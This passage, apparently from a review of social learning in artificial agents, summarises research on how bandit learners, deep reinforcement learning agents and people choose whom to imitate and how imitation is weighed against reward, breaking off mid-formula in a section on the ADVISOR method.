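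If the first agent were absent, the learner would narrowly prefer following the agent at arm 3 to using its own judgement, although the learner gives that arm only a one-in-five chance of being the best. This is because the method favours decisive agents and the learner is still undecided. But following that agent produces rewards from arm 3. If those rewards are disappointing and the reference policy moves to (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), the learner goes back to its own judgement.

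A learner with no experience has a uniform reference policy, which gives the same score to every agent that sticks to one arm, whichever arm it is. Mirzaei and colleagues note that the method therefore cannot recognise an expert at the start. A designer who knows that a relevant expert is present can lower c so that the learner's own experience counts for less.

### Experts, non-experts and irrelevant agents

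The main tests used ten arms that each gave a reward of either 1 or 0. The best arm had a 90% chance of giving 1, and the second best had a 70% chance. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, and Mirzaei and colleagues averaged the results over about 500 runs.

The first experiments paired the learner with a single agent that never learned. When that agent always chose the second-best arm, the worst arm or a random arm, the free-energy learner soon fell back on its own Thompson sampling and did about as well as a solitary learner. Target-UCB, which does not check whether the other agent is worth copying, did badly in these cases. When the other agent always chose the best arm, Target-UCB tended to do better, although changing the free-energy method's settings could close the gap.

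When paired with an agent that was itself still learning, the free-energy learner had lower regret than solitary Thompson sampling every time, even if the other agent used a weaker method. This is possible because a method that is worse on average still does better in some runs, and the learner can follow it then. Target-UCB gained only from agents that learned faster than UCB.

The method also worked when the other agents differed in skill or in the arms available to them. In one test, three agents always chose the worst arm, two chose at random and one always chose the best. The learner followed none of the five bad agents. In another test, one agent started out perfect and gradually became more random while a second did the reverse, and the learner switched from the first to the second. In a third, three agents could each choose from a different set of three of the ten arms, and only one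 of them had access to the learner's best arm. The free-energy learner gained a lot from watching them in the first 200 rounds, but the methods that average everyone's choices did not.

Mirzaei and colleagues also prove that the learner eventually finds the best policy if c is between 0 and 1 and a small constant keeps every probability above zero. The constant keeps the learner exploring, so π_TS eventually concentrates on the best arm. Because c is below 1, the exponent 1/c is above 1, which favours agents that concentrate on one arm. An agent that always chooses the best arm then gets the highest possible score, and the learner ends up following either such an agent or itself.

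This result applies in the limit of unlimited experience and does not bound how much reward the learner loses along the way, so it does not establish the paper's claim that regret is logarithmic. If the small constant stays fixed, the learner will keep pulling worse arms at a tiny rate, and its total regret will eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The method has other weaknesses. If another agent's favourite is only the learner's second-best arm, the learner follows that agent for a while before relying on its own experience. The learner also learns nothing from an agent that reliably chooses badly, even though that agent's choices show which arm to avoid. In every test, only one agent watched the others, so the tests do not show what happens when many agents use the method at once and fewer explore for themselves, which is the situation that produces Rogers' paradox.

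### Trying out demonstrators

A learner can also judge a demonstrator by following it and observing the reward. *Who to Learn from*, by Karimian, Mirzaei and colleagues, treats the choice of demonstrator as a bandit problem in which each agent is an arm. The learner gives every agent, including itself, a preference H, and chooses whom to follow with probability proportional to exp(H). It then takes the action that this agent has chosen most often. If the reward is above the learner's average so far, the learner raises H for every agent that has just made the same choice and lowers it for the others. If the reward is below average, it does the opposite.

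This approach handled demonstrators whose quality changed. In one test, the learner could follow two agents that improved over time or any of a hundred random agents. One of the two quickly learned to choose the best arm 80% of the time, which made it the best to follow at first. The other learned more slowly but reached 100% at round 200, and the learner shifted towards it at about that point.

But trying out demonstrators uses up pulls. Karimian and colleagues found that social learning clearly helped when one expert was hidden among ten random agents and there were 100 arms. It did not help with 100 random agents and only ten arms, because an agent could find the best arm on its own more easily than it could find the expert.

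Averaging did better than their method in a similar case with ten arms, 100 random agents and one other learner. The random agents' choices spread evenly over the arms and cancel out, so the one informed agent still shifts the average. The choices of agents that share a different goal do not cancel out. Averaging is therefore safer among many ignorant agents than among a few knowledgeable ones with a different goal.

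### Choosing someone who wants the same things

People seem to choose whom to imitate partly by the demonstrator's goals. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023), 150 adults were asked to collect coloured gems on a grid, where each colour was worth a different number of points. Participants first watched two simulated agents choose among gems whose values they knew. One agent's choices fitted the participant's own scoring and the other's did not.

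The experimenters then took away some of the information that participants needed to choose for themselves:

| What participants did not know | Followed the agent with the same goals |
|---|---|
| Where the gems were | 63 of 72, in both rounds |
| What a new set of gems was worth | 50 of 72, then 55 of 72 |
| What new gems were worth, with two unfamiliar agents to follow | 52 of 78, then 41 of 78 |

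For the last row, participants had seen each unfamiliar agent make the same choices as one of the original two, but could not compare the new agents with themselves. About two thirds followed the agent that resembled their original match in the first round, but the result in the second was no better than chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some participants were curious about the gem they had not picked the first time. Only 16 of the 78 described this strategy in their own words, and 53 of all 150 participants mentioned choosing at random. Many may therefore not have understood the task.

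The experiment also does not show why participants preferred one agent. They may have thought that both agents wanted the same gems but that one was better at getting them. To rule this out, the instructions stated that the agents were equally capable, but the design provided no way to check whether participants believed this.

As long as the task stays the same, a learner makes the same choice whether it believes another agent is incompetent or just has different goals. The distinction matters when the task changes. The learner can infer little about where things are from an incompetent agent's path, but a competent agent with other goals reliably leads to the things it wants. That agent becomes useful if the learner's own goals change or if the learner can work out what the agent wants.

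### Learning from an agent with opposite tastes

In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can learn in this way. Forty-three participants in a brain scanner watched two agents choose between slot machines that dispensed food. The three machines gave out the same three foods in different proportions, and participants never saw which food came out. They had already learned both agents' tastes, and only one agent had tastes like their own. On a third of the trials, participants chose a machine themselves, knowing they would be asked to eat the food from one of these choices.

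Suppose the observed agent loves crisps and the participant hates them. The agent keeps choosing a machine that mostly dispenses crisps. A pure imitator would choose it too and end up with crisps, but a participant who knows the agent's tastes can infer what the machine dispenses and avoid it. Collette and colleagues call this inverse reinforcement learning, although that term usually refers to inferring what an agent wants, and participants here inferred what the machines contained.

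Participants picked the machine that was best for them about equally often whichever agent they had watched. But after watching the agent with different tastes, they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often, so learning from that agent was harder.

Pure imitation cannot explain this, so Collette and colleagues also tried an imitation model that reversed the agent's apparent preferences when its tastes differed from the participant's. Inverse reinforcement learning explained almost every participant's choices better than this model did. Both models predicted choices of the best and worst machines reasonably well. They differed most on the middle machine, which some participants chose much more often than others did after watching the agent with different tastes.

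Shared goals are therefore necessary for straightforward copying but not for learning from others. A demonstrator with opposite goals can be nearly as informative as one with the same goals, if the learner knows those goals. Participants in this experiment had learned them beforehand and passed a test on them. A learner that had to infer both the demonstrator's goals and the machines' contents from the same choices would often be unable to separate the two.

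Inference also helps when everyone has the same goal but rewards are hidden. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (2022) simulated groups whose members inferred from each other's behaviour who was currently being rewarded, and compared them with groups whose members copied someone at random. The groups that made inferences benefited more from being large, and already performed much better with three members.

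### Deciding whether to watch

A learner can also decide when to stop watching another agent by working out what that agent wants. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) models this decision in a treasure hunt. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others want and believe.) The player has to reach a particular treasure chest, which may be behind a red or a blue barrier. To pass a barrier, the player needs an amulet of the same colour, and only one of the wizards of that colour has it. A second player knows where the amulets are but may be heading for a different chest. On each turn, the first player can either move or, for a smaller penalty, watch the other player take one step.

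The model uses the second player's moves so far to estimate how likely it is to be going for each chest. For each possibility, it simulates what the second player would do next, what the learner would find out by watching, and how much shorter the learner's own route would then be. It watches only if

U(watch) > U(act),

where each U is minus the total expected cost of reaching the chest.

For example, suppose the learner loses 2 points for each move and 1 point for each step it spends watching. One of two wizards has the amulet, and they stand ten steps away in opposite directions. If the learner guesses, it will be wrong half the time and have to walk an extra 20 steps, so guessing loses it 20 points on average. Watching three steps would show which way the other player is going. If that player certainly needs the same amulet, watching saves 20 − 3 = 17 points. If there is a 50% chance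 that it does, the saving drops to 7. If the wizards are each one step away, a wrong guess adds only two steps, so guessing loses 2 points on average, which is less than the 3 points lost by watching.

Ying and colleagues tested the model on 206 people and 54 versions of the game. The number of steps people watched correlated strongly with the model's predictions (r = 0.83). On one map, participants watched for 2.9 steps on average, and for 7.0 when the map had two more wizards. Participants stopped watching after about four steps when the other player turned out to be heading for an irrelevant chest. Most did not watch at all when the wizards were close to them and far from the other player.

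The researchers also removed parts of the model to see how much each contributed:

| | Average cost per game |
|---|---|
| Always watches until the other player finishes or meets a wizard | 86.0 |
| Compares costs, but assumes the other player has the same goal | 83.7 |
| Infers goals, but ignores the cost of watching | 78.9 |
| Infers goals and compares costs | 76.7 |
| People | 77.4 |

Inferring goals saved more than comparing costs did. The averages have standard errors of about 4 points, so they do not clearly separate the two best models. The game also made inference unusually easy, because there was only one player to watch, the learner knew that player was fully informed, and there were only three possible goals.

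### Choosing teachers by the progress they bring

A robot learning many skills may need a different teacher for each. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, built a learner called SGIM-ACTS that tracks how much it improves with each teacher, without trying to work out what the teachers know or want.

At the start of each episode, SGIM-ACTS chooses what to practise and how. It can explore by itself, or it can ask a teacher for a demonstration and either imitate the movement or emulate the result. At the end, it measures how much closer it can now get to its goal. It divides the possible goals into regions, and for each region R and strategy σ it calculates

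interest(R, σ) = average recent progress / cost of σ.

In 70% of episodes, the agent picks a region and strategy with probability proportional to how far their interest exceeds the lowest value, then picks a random goal in that region. In another 25%, it picks the region and strategy the same way but practises near the goal on which it has done worst. In the remaining 5%, it chooses everything at random, which gives neglected teachers another chance.

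The penalty was 2 for using a teacher and 1 for exploring alone. If emulating a teacher has recently brought progress of 0.3 per episode and practising alone 0.2, dividing each by its penalty gives interest values of 0.15 and 0.2, so the learner is more likely to practise alone.

Measuring the learner's progress has an advantage over measuring the teacher's skill, because even a highly skilled teacher brings no progress in something the learner has already mastered or cannot yet follow. Progress also reflects goals, competence and abilities together, since a shortcoming in any of them reduces it.

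Nguyen and Oudeyer tested SGIM-ACTS on a simulated one-joint arm that learned to throw a ball to different distances and heights and to place it at different angles. Placing was harder because the arm had to be almost still when it let go. One of its three teachers could throw, and the other two could place. The learner misread part of one placing teacher's movements, so it could emulate that teacher's results but not imitate its actions.

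After 8,000 movements, SGIM-ACTS had a lower average error than learners that used only one strategy, including random exploration, self-directed practice, and imitation or emulation of any single teacher. For placing, it seldom chose the throwing teacher. It seldom imitated the third teacher, but emulated that teacher about as often as the second. Over time it relied less on teachers and practised more by itself.

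The drawback is that the learner has to try every strategy. With three teachers and two ways of copying each, it had seven strategies to compare in every region. Nguyen and Oudeyer found that it often used unhelpful teachers for throwing, because it learned to throw early, while it was still sampling every strategy. A robot with 50 possible teachers would have 101 strategies to compare, and it might learn many of the skills before it finished the comparison.

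### Cheap cues and thin evidence

Keeping a detailed model of every other agent is expensive, so it may be better to rely on a rough cue. Taylor-Davies and Lucas compare ways of representing other agents by

(1 − w) · (expected reward) − w · (information stored),

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much storage matters. A learner could store each agent's full preferences, or it could assign each agent to a group and store only the average preferences of each group. With 100 agents in four equal groups, the labels take 2 bits each, or 200 bits in total, and the learner stores four sets of preferences instead of 100.

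In the simulations, individual models were always at least as good as group labels when storage mattered little, and group labels were at least as good when it mattered a lot. In between, the better choice depended on how much members of the same group differed compared with the differences between groups. A group label is useful if the groups want different things and their members largely agree. The participants who followed an unfamiliar agent because it had made similar choices to a familiar one may have been using a group label as a shortcut.

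These simulations assume that the learner already knows the groups and that all agents are equally competent. Taylor-Davies and Lucas also measure cost only by the amount of information and do not model how many observations the learner needs to obtain it.

When a learner has made only a few choices, many agents with unrelated goals can match them by luck. Suppose the learner has made three choices between two options and looks for agents that chose the same way each time. An agent with unrelated goals has a one in eight chance of matching all three, so about five out of 40 such agents will. After ten choices, the chance of a lucky match falls to 1 in 1,024.

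Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, studied this problem using 14,000 people's ratings of 100 jokes. They simulated people who had heard only some of the jokes and used others' ratings to predict which of the rest they would like. People who had rated many jokes did best by relying mostly on others with similar ratings. People who had rated few did better by using everyone's average rating, despite the differences in taste, because their estimates of similarity were unreliable.

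People varied a lot in how much experience they needed before relying on similar people became worthwhile. Those with mainstream tastes, who resembled most other people about equally, did well with the average however many jokes they had rated. People with unusual tastes resembled some people much more than others, so they could gain the most from finding someone similar. Analytis and colleagues had explicit ratings, which are more informative about a person's tastes than a single observed choice, so a learner that sees only actions would probably need even more shared experience.

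A learner with unusual goals and little experience can rely on neither method, because the average reflects goals it does not share and it cannot yet tell which agents are similar to it. It would do better to explore for itself at first. The rewards it receives help it choose its own actions and give it something to compare with other agents' choices.

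## Do reward-seeking agents learn to copy without being told to?

Schlag's proportional imitators and the free-energy learner copy because their designers programmed them to. Researchers have looked for learned copying mainly in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns to act from rewards.

### Where copying strategies come from

Barfuss and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement about the origin of rules such as "copy the majority". The traditional view is that these rules are fixed heuristics, each suited to a particular kind of situation. Researchers who take this view can compare how well different rules spread under natural selection, but because they start from a list of rules, they cannot explain how the rules arose.

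Another view is that individuals use Bayesian inference, updating their beliefs according to the strength of each piece of evidence. They would treat someone else's choice as evidence to weigh against their own. Bayesian models have predicted people's behaviour better than simple heuristics have, but they describe the best strategy without explaining how anyone acquires it.

More recently, many researchers have argued that copying strategies come from ordinary reward learning. An animal that finds food after joining a crowd learns to join crowds, just as it might learn to follow a smell. If so, copying strategies could change within one lifetime, whereas natural selection takes many generations to change them.

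Bayesian inference and reward learning could both be part of the answer. Rewards might train a network over many episodes to weigh evidence sensibly within each one. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes its trained agents in roughly these terms.

Artificial agents are useful for testing the reward-learning view because researchers control what an agent starts with. If a network without a copying rule learns one from reward alone, the rule does not have to be inborn, although this would not prove that people or animals learn theirs the same way.

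### Rediscovering "copy the best"

In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) trained a neural network to find a copying strategy. In the task, 100 agents search the 32,768 possible strings of 15 binary digits for one with a high score. Each digit's effect on the score depends on several other digits, so an agent that improves its string one digit at a time can get stuck.

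At each of 200 steps, an agent sees the strings and scores of three other agents chosen at random, and the network outputs a probability for each digit of the agent's next string. The network also receives the rank of each score and how common each string is, without any indication of what these numbers mean. Each agent's reward is its own score.

The network began by producing random strings. After about 1,500 rounds of training it copied the most common string it saw, and after about 2,500 it copied the highest-scoring one. Finally, it learned to copy the highest-scoring string only if that string beat the agent's own, and otherwise to try a random one. Its average score was 83.0 out of 100. The best of 12 hand-written rules worked in much the same way and averaged 77.5.

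Networks trained on different tasks also differed in how exactly they copied. When the scores of all strings changed every 50 steps, the network reproduced a digit of the best string 99.4% of the time, compared with 92.7% in a smoother task with twice as many steps. If those rates held for all 15 digits, about 92% of copies would be perfect in the first task and 32% in the second. Each network outperformed the other in the task it had trained on, but did much worse in the other task.

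Reward learning can therefore produce a familiar heuristic and tune it to the environment. But Ha and Jeong supplied the ranks and frequencies, and training took longer without them. All 100 agents also used the same network, so no agent could stop searching while the rest continued. The experiment does not show whether agents that learned separately would keep searching or free ride as in Rogers' model.

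### Experts that know where the goal is

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Heess and colleagues, 2019), the learner saw another agent, the teacher, moving around a grid. Like most learners, it was not given a list of what the other agent did and earned. The grid had two rooms, and the goal was in one of their eight corners. The teacher knew which one. The learner earned reward only by reaching the goal itself, and nothing in its program distinguished the teacher from the rest of the scene.

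The teacher made no difference to the learner's final performance when the learner could see the goal. When the goal was hidden, a lone learner had to search 4.5 corners on average, while a learner that could see the teacher eventually learned to reach the goal in fewer steps. In a grid with four rooms, the lone learner sometimes failed to find the hidden goal, while the learner with a teacher kept finding it quickly.

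Borsa and colleagues also tested learners that could see only the area around them. The teacher helped these learners even when the goal was visible from nearby, because the teacher's path gave clues about where to look. The learner stayed close to the teacher and followed it to the goal. A learner that could also move diagonally did so more than half the time, although its teacher could not, so it was not just repeating the teacher's actions.

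Learners could also use a teacher they should not follow. As Ying and colleagues point out, most studies of social learning use tasks in which everyone has the same goal. Borsa and colleagues instead gave the learner and teacher opposing goals. One fruit was good for the learner and bad for the teacher, the other was the reverse, and only the teacher could tell them apart. A learner with memory watched which fruit the teacher went for and took the other.

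In another version, neither agent could tell the fruits apart, but the teacher changed colour after eating one, which showed whether the fruit was good or bad. The learner learned to wait for the teacher to try a fruit first. A bad fruit was worth −0.1, so waiting was only 0.05 points better on average than a random first guess.

Borsa and colleagues explain that a teacher that does not interfere cannot make the best possible policy worse, because a learner that sees the teacher can still use any policy that ignores it. Seeing the teacher also gives the learner new policies to choose from, but does not guarantee that it will find a better one.

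### Why watching can teach a learner nothing

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary reinforcement learners usually failed to benefit from experts that were more skilled than they were but had no hidden information.

They explain the problem with an example in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal behind it. Only the goal gives a reward. A learner that has never opened the door watches an expert do so. Many deep reinforcement learners adjust their policy in the direction of the policy gradient,

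Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · R_t,

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode. The term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in the network's weights that would make the action taken at step t more likely, and R_t is the discounted reward the learner received after that step. If the learner received no reward in the episode, every R_t is zero and so is the sum. The learner has seen the door open, but its weights do not change.

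Learners that estimate values have a similar problem. After many unrewarded episodes, all their estimates have fallen to zero. When such a learner sees the open door, it updates its estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state, which is 0 + γ · 0 = 0. Its estimate is already zero, so there is no error from which it could learn about doors.

This argument applies only until the learner starts to earn reward. Borsa's learners could find the goal by searching the corners, which may be why they could then discover that following the teacher was faster.

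Ndousse and colleagues' solution is to give the network a second task, which is to predict the next image it will see from the current image and its own action. The network is penalised by the average size of its errors:

(1/T) · Σ | s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1} |,

where s is the actual image, ŝ is the predicted one and T is the number of steps. An expert opening a door now causes a prediction error, so the weights change even without a reward. To predict well, the network also has to anticipate what the expert will do.

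This penalty has a weight in the training objective, but it scores the network's predictions rather than how closely its actions resemble the expert's. If following an expert earns little reward, the learner is free to stop.

### Letting the expert make the mistakes

Ndousse and colleagues tested this idea in a game called Goal Cycle. Agents move around a 13 by 13 grid with obstacles and have to repeatedly visit three identical-looking goal tiles in a hidden order that changes between episodes. An agent gets +1 for the first goal it reaches and for each later goal in the right order, and −1.5 for a goal in the wrong order. Its colour shifts from red towards blue as it earns rewards and back after a mistake, so other agents can see how well it is doing.

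After the first goal, guessing randomly between the other two earns 0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 1.5 = −0.25 points on average. One guess would reveal the order and let the agent gain points for the rest of the episode, but a beginner has not yet learned to use that information, so visiting more goals tends to lose it points. To produce experts, Ndousse and colleagues had to start with a smaller penalty and raise it gradually.

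They trained each kind of learner five times from different random starting points:

| Learner | Result |
|---|---|
| Alone, with the prediction task | Stopped after one goal in every run |
| With experts, no extra task | Stopped after one goal in every run |
| With experts, reproducing the current image | Better, but worse than with the prediction task |
| With experts, predicting the next image | Outscored the experts in most runs |

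The average combines runs that reached the experts' level with runs that learned nothing useful. Goal Cycle does not exactly match the door example, because the first goal always gives a reward. But a learner gets that reward without watching anyone, so it does not train the network to keep track of the experts.

The successful learners beat the experts by waiting. An expert had to guess the order at the start of each episode and lost 1.5 points half the time, whereas a learner watched the expert guess and followed only once the order was clear. An agent trained by behaviour cloning did not gain this advantage because it also copied the experts' guessing.

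Learners with weaker experts still did better than learners that trained alone, but only one run in five outscored those experts.

Copying did not emerge when Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty. A random guess then earned +0.5 on average, so agents could gain reward by trial and error from the start. In a later test with four goals, learners trained this way performed much like the experts. The absence of copying fits Rogers' model, in which copying spreads only if individual learning carries a large enough penalty.

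Ndousse and colleagues also tested the trained learners, without further training, in Goal Cycle with four goals, a set of four rooms and a maze. Each environment contained new experts that had mastered it. Learners that had come to rely on experts followed the new ones and did better than agents trained alone or by behaviour cloning. With four goals and in the maze, they also did better than the original experts. In the maze, they did well even when two other agents were moving at random.

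The learners carried their habit of following an expert into new environments, and every one of those environments included an expert. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the learners would cope in a new environment on their own.

### Dependence on experts

A learner that can always follow an expert does not have to learn the task. In one of the successful runs that Ndousse and colleagues tracked, the learner at first did well both with experts and alone, but after about 500,000 episodes it began to do worse alone. It followed experts when they were present and avoided exploring when they were absent.

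Borsa and colleagues' learner depended even more on its teacher. Without the teacher, it went to a goal if it could see one, and otherwise waited in its starting room for the teacher to appear. It had crossed the other rooms many times but had not retained enough to find its own way. Built-in copying can have the same effect. In Keßler and colleagues' simulations, one kind of follower did worse than a solitary learner after the expert left.

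The remedy in both cases was to make the learner practise alone. Borsa and colleagues hid the teacher a quarter of the time, then half, then three quarters, and finally all the time. By the end, the learner could complete the task by itself.

After about 500,000 episodes, Ndousse and colleagues continued training the learner with 75% of episodes alone and 25% with experts. It kept its ability to work alone and still used experts when they were present. It also did better alone than agents that had only ever trained alone, because it had in effect learned from the experts how to find the right order, which those agents had never discovered. This result comes from a single run, and Ndousse and colleagues did not compare other mixtures.

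### Remembering what the expert did

These remedies teach an agent to do a particular task alone. An agent in an unfamiliar place would benefit more from being able to watch a short demonstration, remember it and carry on after the demonstrator leaves. Bhoopchand and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents to do this in a 3D version of Goal Cycle with bumpy ground and obstacles. The order of the goals changed every episode, and visiting a wrong goal earned a reward of −1. Agents could go round the cycle in either direction, so a random order had a one in three chance of being correct with four goals and a one in 12 chance with five.

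To measure how much an agent gets from an expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare its scores in three conditions:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E.

CT stands for cultural transmission. A_full is the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole episode, A_half is its score when the expert leaves halfway, A_solo is its score alone, and E is the expert's own score. If an agent scores zero alone, and follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing, A_full equals E and A_half equals half of E, so CT is 0.75. If it also remembers the route perfectly, CT is 1.

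In a simple world with four goals, the agent went through four stages:

| Stage of training | What the agent did | CT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned to move around | Near 0 |
| 2 | Followed the expert | 0.75 |
| 3 | Followed, then continued alone | Close to 1 |
| 4 | Found the order by its own experiments | Back towards 0 |

CT fell in the last stage because the agent no longer needed the expert. The agent's score kept rising, and it eventually went round the goals more efficiently than the expert. A low CT can therefore mean either that an agent has failed to learn from others or that it no longer needs to.

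In a similar world with five goals, agents that trained without an expert scored zero because they learned to avoid the goals. For agents that trained with an expert, copying was a step towards learning successfully on their own.

Agents also scored zero if they had no memory or if the researchers removed the "attention loss", an extra task in which the network predicts where the other player is. Like Ndousse and colleagues' prediction task, the attention loss does not reward copying, but in both experiments reward alone did not make agents learn from an expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the attention loss to the tendency of human infants to notice faces and the movement of living things. Their results suggest that an agent can learn a copying strategy from reward if it already has some tendency to attend to others.

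To make agents remember, Bhoopchand and colleagues used "expert dropout". At every step of a training episode, the expert had some chance of disappearing, or of reappearing if it was already gone. While the expert was gone, an agent could keep earning reward only if it remembered the route.

They tested this by showing agents an expert for 900 steps and then leaving them alone for another 8,100. Agents trained with dropout continued to do well for several more 900-step periods, although their training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. Agents trained without dropout could not continue once the expert had left. The method also worked with routes recorded from a human player, but all of them came from one member of the research team.

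### When the expert is wrong

The trained agents copied the expert very closely. In 1,000 trials, the expert went round the goals in one of two correct directions, both of which gave the same reward. Every cycle the agent completed was in the expert's direction.

The agent copied bad demonstrations just as faithfully. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order and then left, the agent kept following that order despite the penalties. It had trained only with nearly perfect experts, so it had never had a reason to check whether following a demonstration earned reward.

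An agent that is still learning ought to copy less when copying stops earning reward, but this agent's weights were fixed after training. It could respond to a bad expert only in ways it had already learned, and it had not learned to stop copying one. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training agents with a mixture of experts, including some that make mistakes or have other goals.

### Following and exploring across generations

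In these experiments, the expert's skill was fixed. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, asked whether agents could also build on what earlier learners had discovered. In their simulations, each new generation shared its environment with agents from the previous generation. Every agent received only its own reward, with no bonus for copying.

The new agent sees its predecessor less and less often. If it has K trials, numbered from 0, the predecessor is visible on each step of trial k with probability

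1 − k / (K − 1).

With four trials, this gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In the last trial the agent must act alone, and its actions become the demonstration for the next generation.

Cook and colleagues tried two versions. In one, the agents' weights stay fixed after initial training, and each generation learns only by updating its memory during an episode. In the other, each generation is a new network that trains from scratch. The tasks were to work out a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals in a hidden order, and find a short route between cities.

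In both versions, successive generations did better than a single agent with the same total experience. When new networks learned the digit sequence, they needed only one generation of learning from predecessors to beat an agent that had trained alone for as long as five generations. On the route task, the new networks passed such an agent after two generations but improved little after that.

Part of this gain came from starting afresh, because an agent that trains for a long time can settle too early on a mediocre policy. Resetting part of a single agent's network also helped on the digit task. Combining resets with learning from predecessors worked best, so learning from predecessors contributed to the gain too.

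In the version with fixed weights, a good demonstrator can hold back exploration. During the initial training, agents watched an "oracle" that knew the answer but sometimes made mistakes. On the digit task, agents trained with a very accurate oracle did worse in the later test across generations. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the agents having learned to follow others at the expense of learning for themselves. If the oracle was too random, agents did not learn to use others' behaviour at all.

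The best oracle for the goal task was more accurate, though still imperfect, probably because agents in that task had to find another agent and keep up with it, which was harder. Even so, their performance usually dropped slightly in the last trial or two, when they were mostly or entirely alone.

Ndousse and colleagues found the opposite, that learners did better with better experts. But their learners only had to do well while experts were present, whereas Cook and colleagues' agents had to improve on their predecessors, which required exploration.

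The researchers also made some of the choices about whom to copy. In the goal task, they picked the best agent of each generation as the demonstrator. In the digit task, new agents saw the whole previous generation and had to learn from reward which members to follow.

### Richer worlds

More recent work has studied learned copying beyond the setting of a beginner and an expert on a grid. Barfuss and colleagues' agents learned to copy each other with no expert present. The 2026 paper *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* applies the approach to language models, training a student model to learn from a teacher's feedback in a dialogue. This setting is easier in one respect, because a teacher that gives feedback is more helpful than an expert that ignores the learner.

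Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, found much less benefit in a game modelled on Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, and earn reward for 22 achievements. A learner averaged 15.4 achievements per episode when it trained alongside experts it could not see, 14.4 when it could see them, and 15.4 when it could see them and also had a prediction task based on Ndousse and colleagues' method. The CT scores were −0.06 without the prediction task and −0.01 with it, both with a margin of about 0.08.

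However, the test was unlikely to detect a benefit. The experts averaged only 15.8 achievements, so even a learner that matched them throughout would have had a CT of about 0.03, well within the margin of error.

In a more informative experiment, Ye and colleagues had four agents learn together. The agents tended to drift apart, which left them few chances to watch one another. When the researchers added a reward for staying close, the agents learned to follow each other but earned less from the game itself. Ye and colleagues suggest that the agents gained too little from watching to make up for the exploring and gathering they gave up.

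The agents still benefited from one another's work. More than 90% of the time that an agent used a crafting table, which players need to make tools, another agent had built it, compared with the 75% expected by chance. Using another agent's table saved an agent from collecting the wood to build its own. Agents in a group also reached some of the harder achievements more often than an agent playing alone.

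## How should imitation be weighed against reward when the teacher may mislead?

Agents trained on reward alone often fail to learn from an expert they can see. Designers can address this by adding imitation to the training objective, but they must then decide how much weight to give it relative to reward. This is hard because a teacher can mislead a learner even when the teacher's own choices are all correct.

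### The Poisoned Doors

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an agent that faces N doors. The first has a lock with a long code that never changes, and opening it earns a reward of 1. The other doors are unlocked. One gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the door that gives 2 changes at random every episode.

The teacher knows which unlocked door is good and always opens it. The learner lacks this information, and sees the teacher open a different door each time. The closest it can come to imitating the teacher is to open one of the unlocked doors at random, which gives an expected reward of

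[2 − 2(N − 2)] / (N − 1) = −2(N − 3) / (N − 1).

With four doors this is −2/3. A learner that entered the code would earn 1 every time.

Weihs and colleagues prove a general result behind the example, which they call policy averaging. If o is what the learner observes in state s, a perfectly trained imitator ends up with the policy

π_IL(o) = average of π_teach(s) over all states s that look like o.

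This happens because imitators usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, −Σ π_teach(a | s) · log π(a | o). The learner must use the same policy in all states that look the same to it, so only the teacher's average behaviour across those states affects the loss, and the loss is smallest when the learner matches that average. With four doors, the average is one third for each unlocked door and zero for the locked one. More demonstrations would not change this average.

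The imitation gap is the difference between the teacher's policy and this best possible copy. The gap can waste time as well as lose reward. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with a goal at one end, where the teacher knows which end but the learner can see only a short distance. The teacher goes left in half the episodes and right in the rest, so its imitator wanders at random until it sees an end of the corridor. If the corridor extends ten steps each way and the learner can see one step ahead, the imitator takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 19 for a learner that walks to one end and turns round if the goal is not there.

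In a two-dimensional version of the task, Weihs and colleagues trained learners on teachers with different ranges of vision. Learners did almost as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. Their performance dropped sharply when the teacher saw slightly further, although the largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst results.

### Fixed weights and schedules

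The simplest way to combine imitation with reward is to give imitation a fixed weight. But no single weight suits the whole Poisoned Doors task, because the teacher's choice of door is useless to the learner, while its advice on the code could be very useful.

Designers also often train an agent to imitate first and then switch to reward. Weihs and colleagues point out that this has worked well in Go, robotics and navigation. The imitation gap helps explain why the second stage is useful. But an agent trained to imitate the teacher in the Poisoned Doors never tries the locked door. If the code has ten digits, a random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right, so the agent would have been better off without the first stage.

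Gradually lowering the imitation weight makes the change less abrupt. But the weight still depends on how long training has lasted, and a task may require the agent to switch between imitation and exploration throughout an episode.

### Can the learner predict the teacher?

Weihs and colleagues' own method, ADVISOR, sets the weight separately in each state. It trains an auxiliary policy that only imitates the teacher and sees only what the learner sees. Where the auxiliary policy predicts the teacher's actions well, the learner imitates. Elsewhere, it learns from reward. The loss in state s is

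w(s) · (cross-entropy with the teacher) + (1 − w(s)) · (reward-based loss),

with

w(s) = exp(−α · KL(π_teach‖π_aux)),

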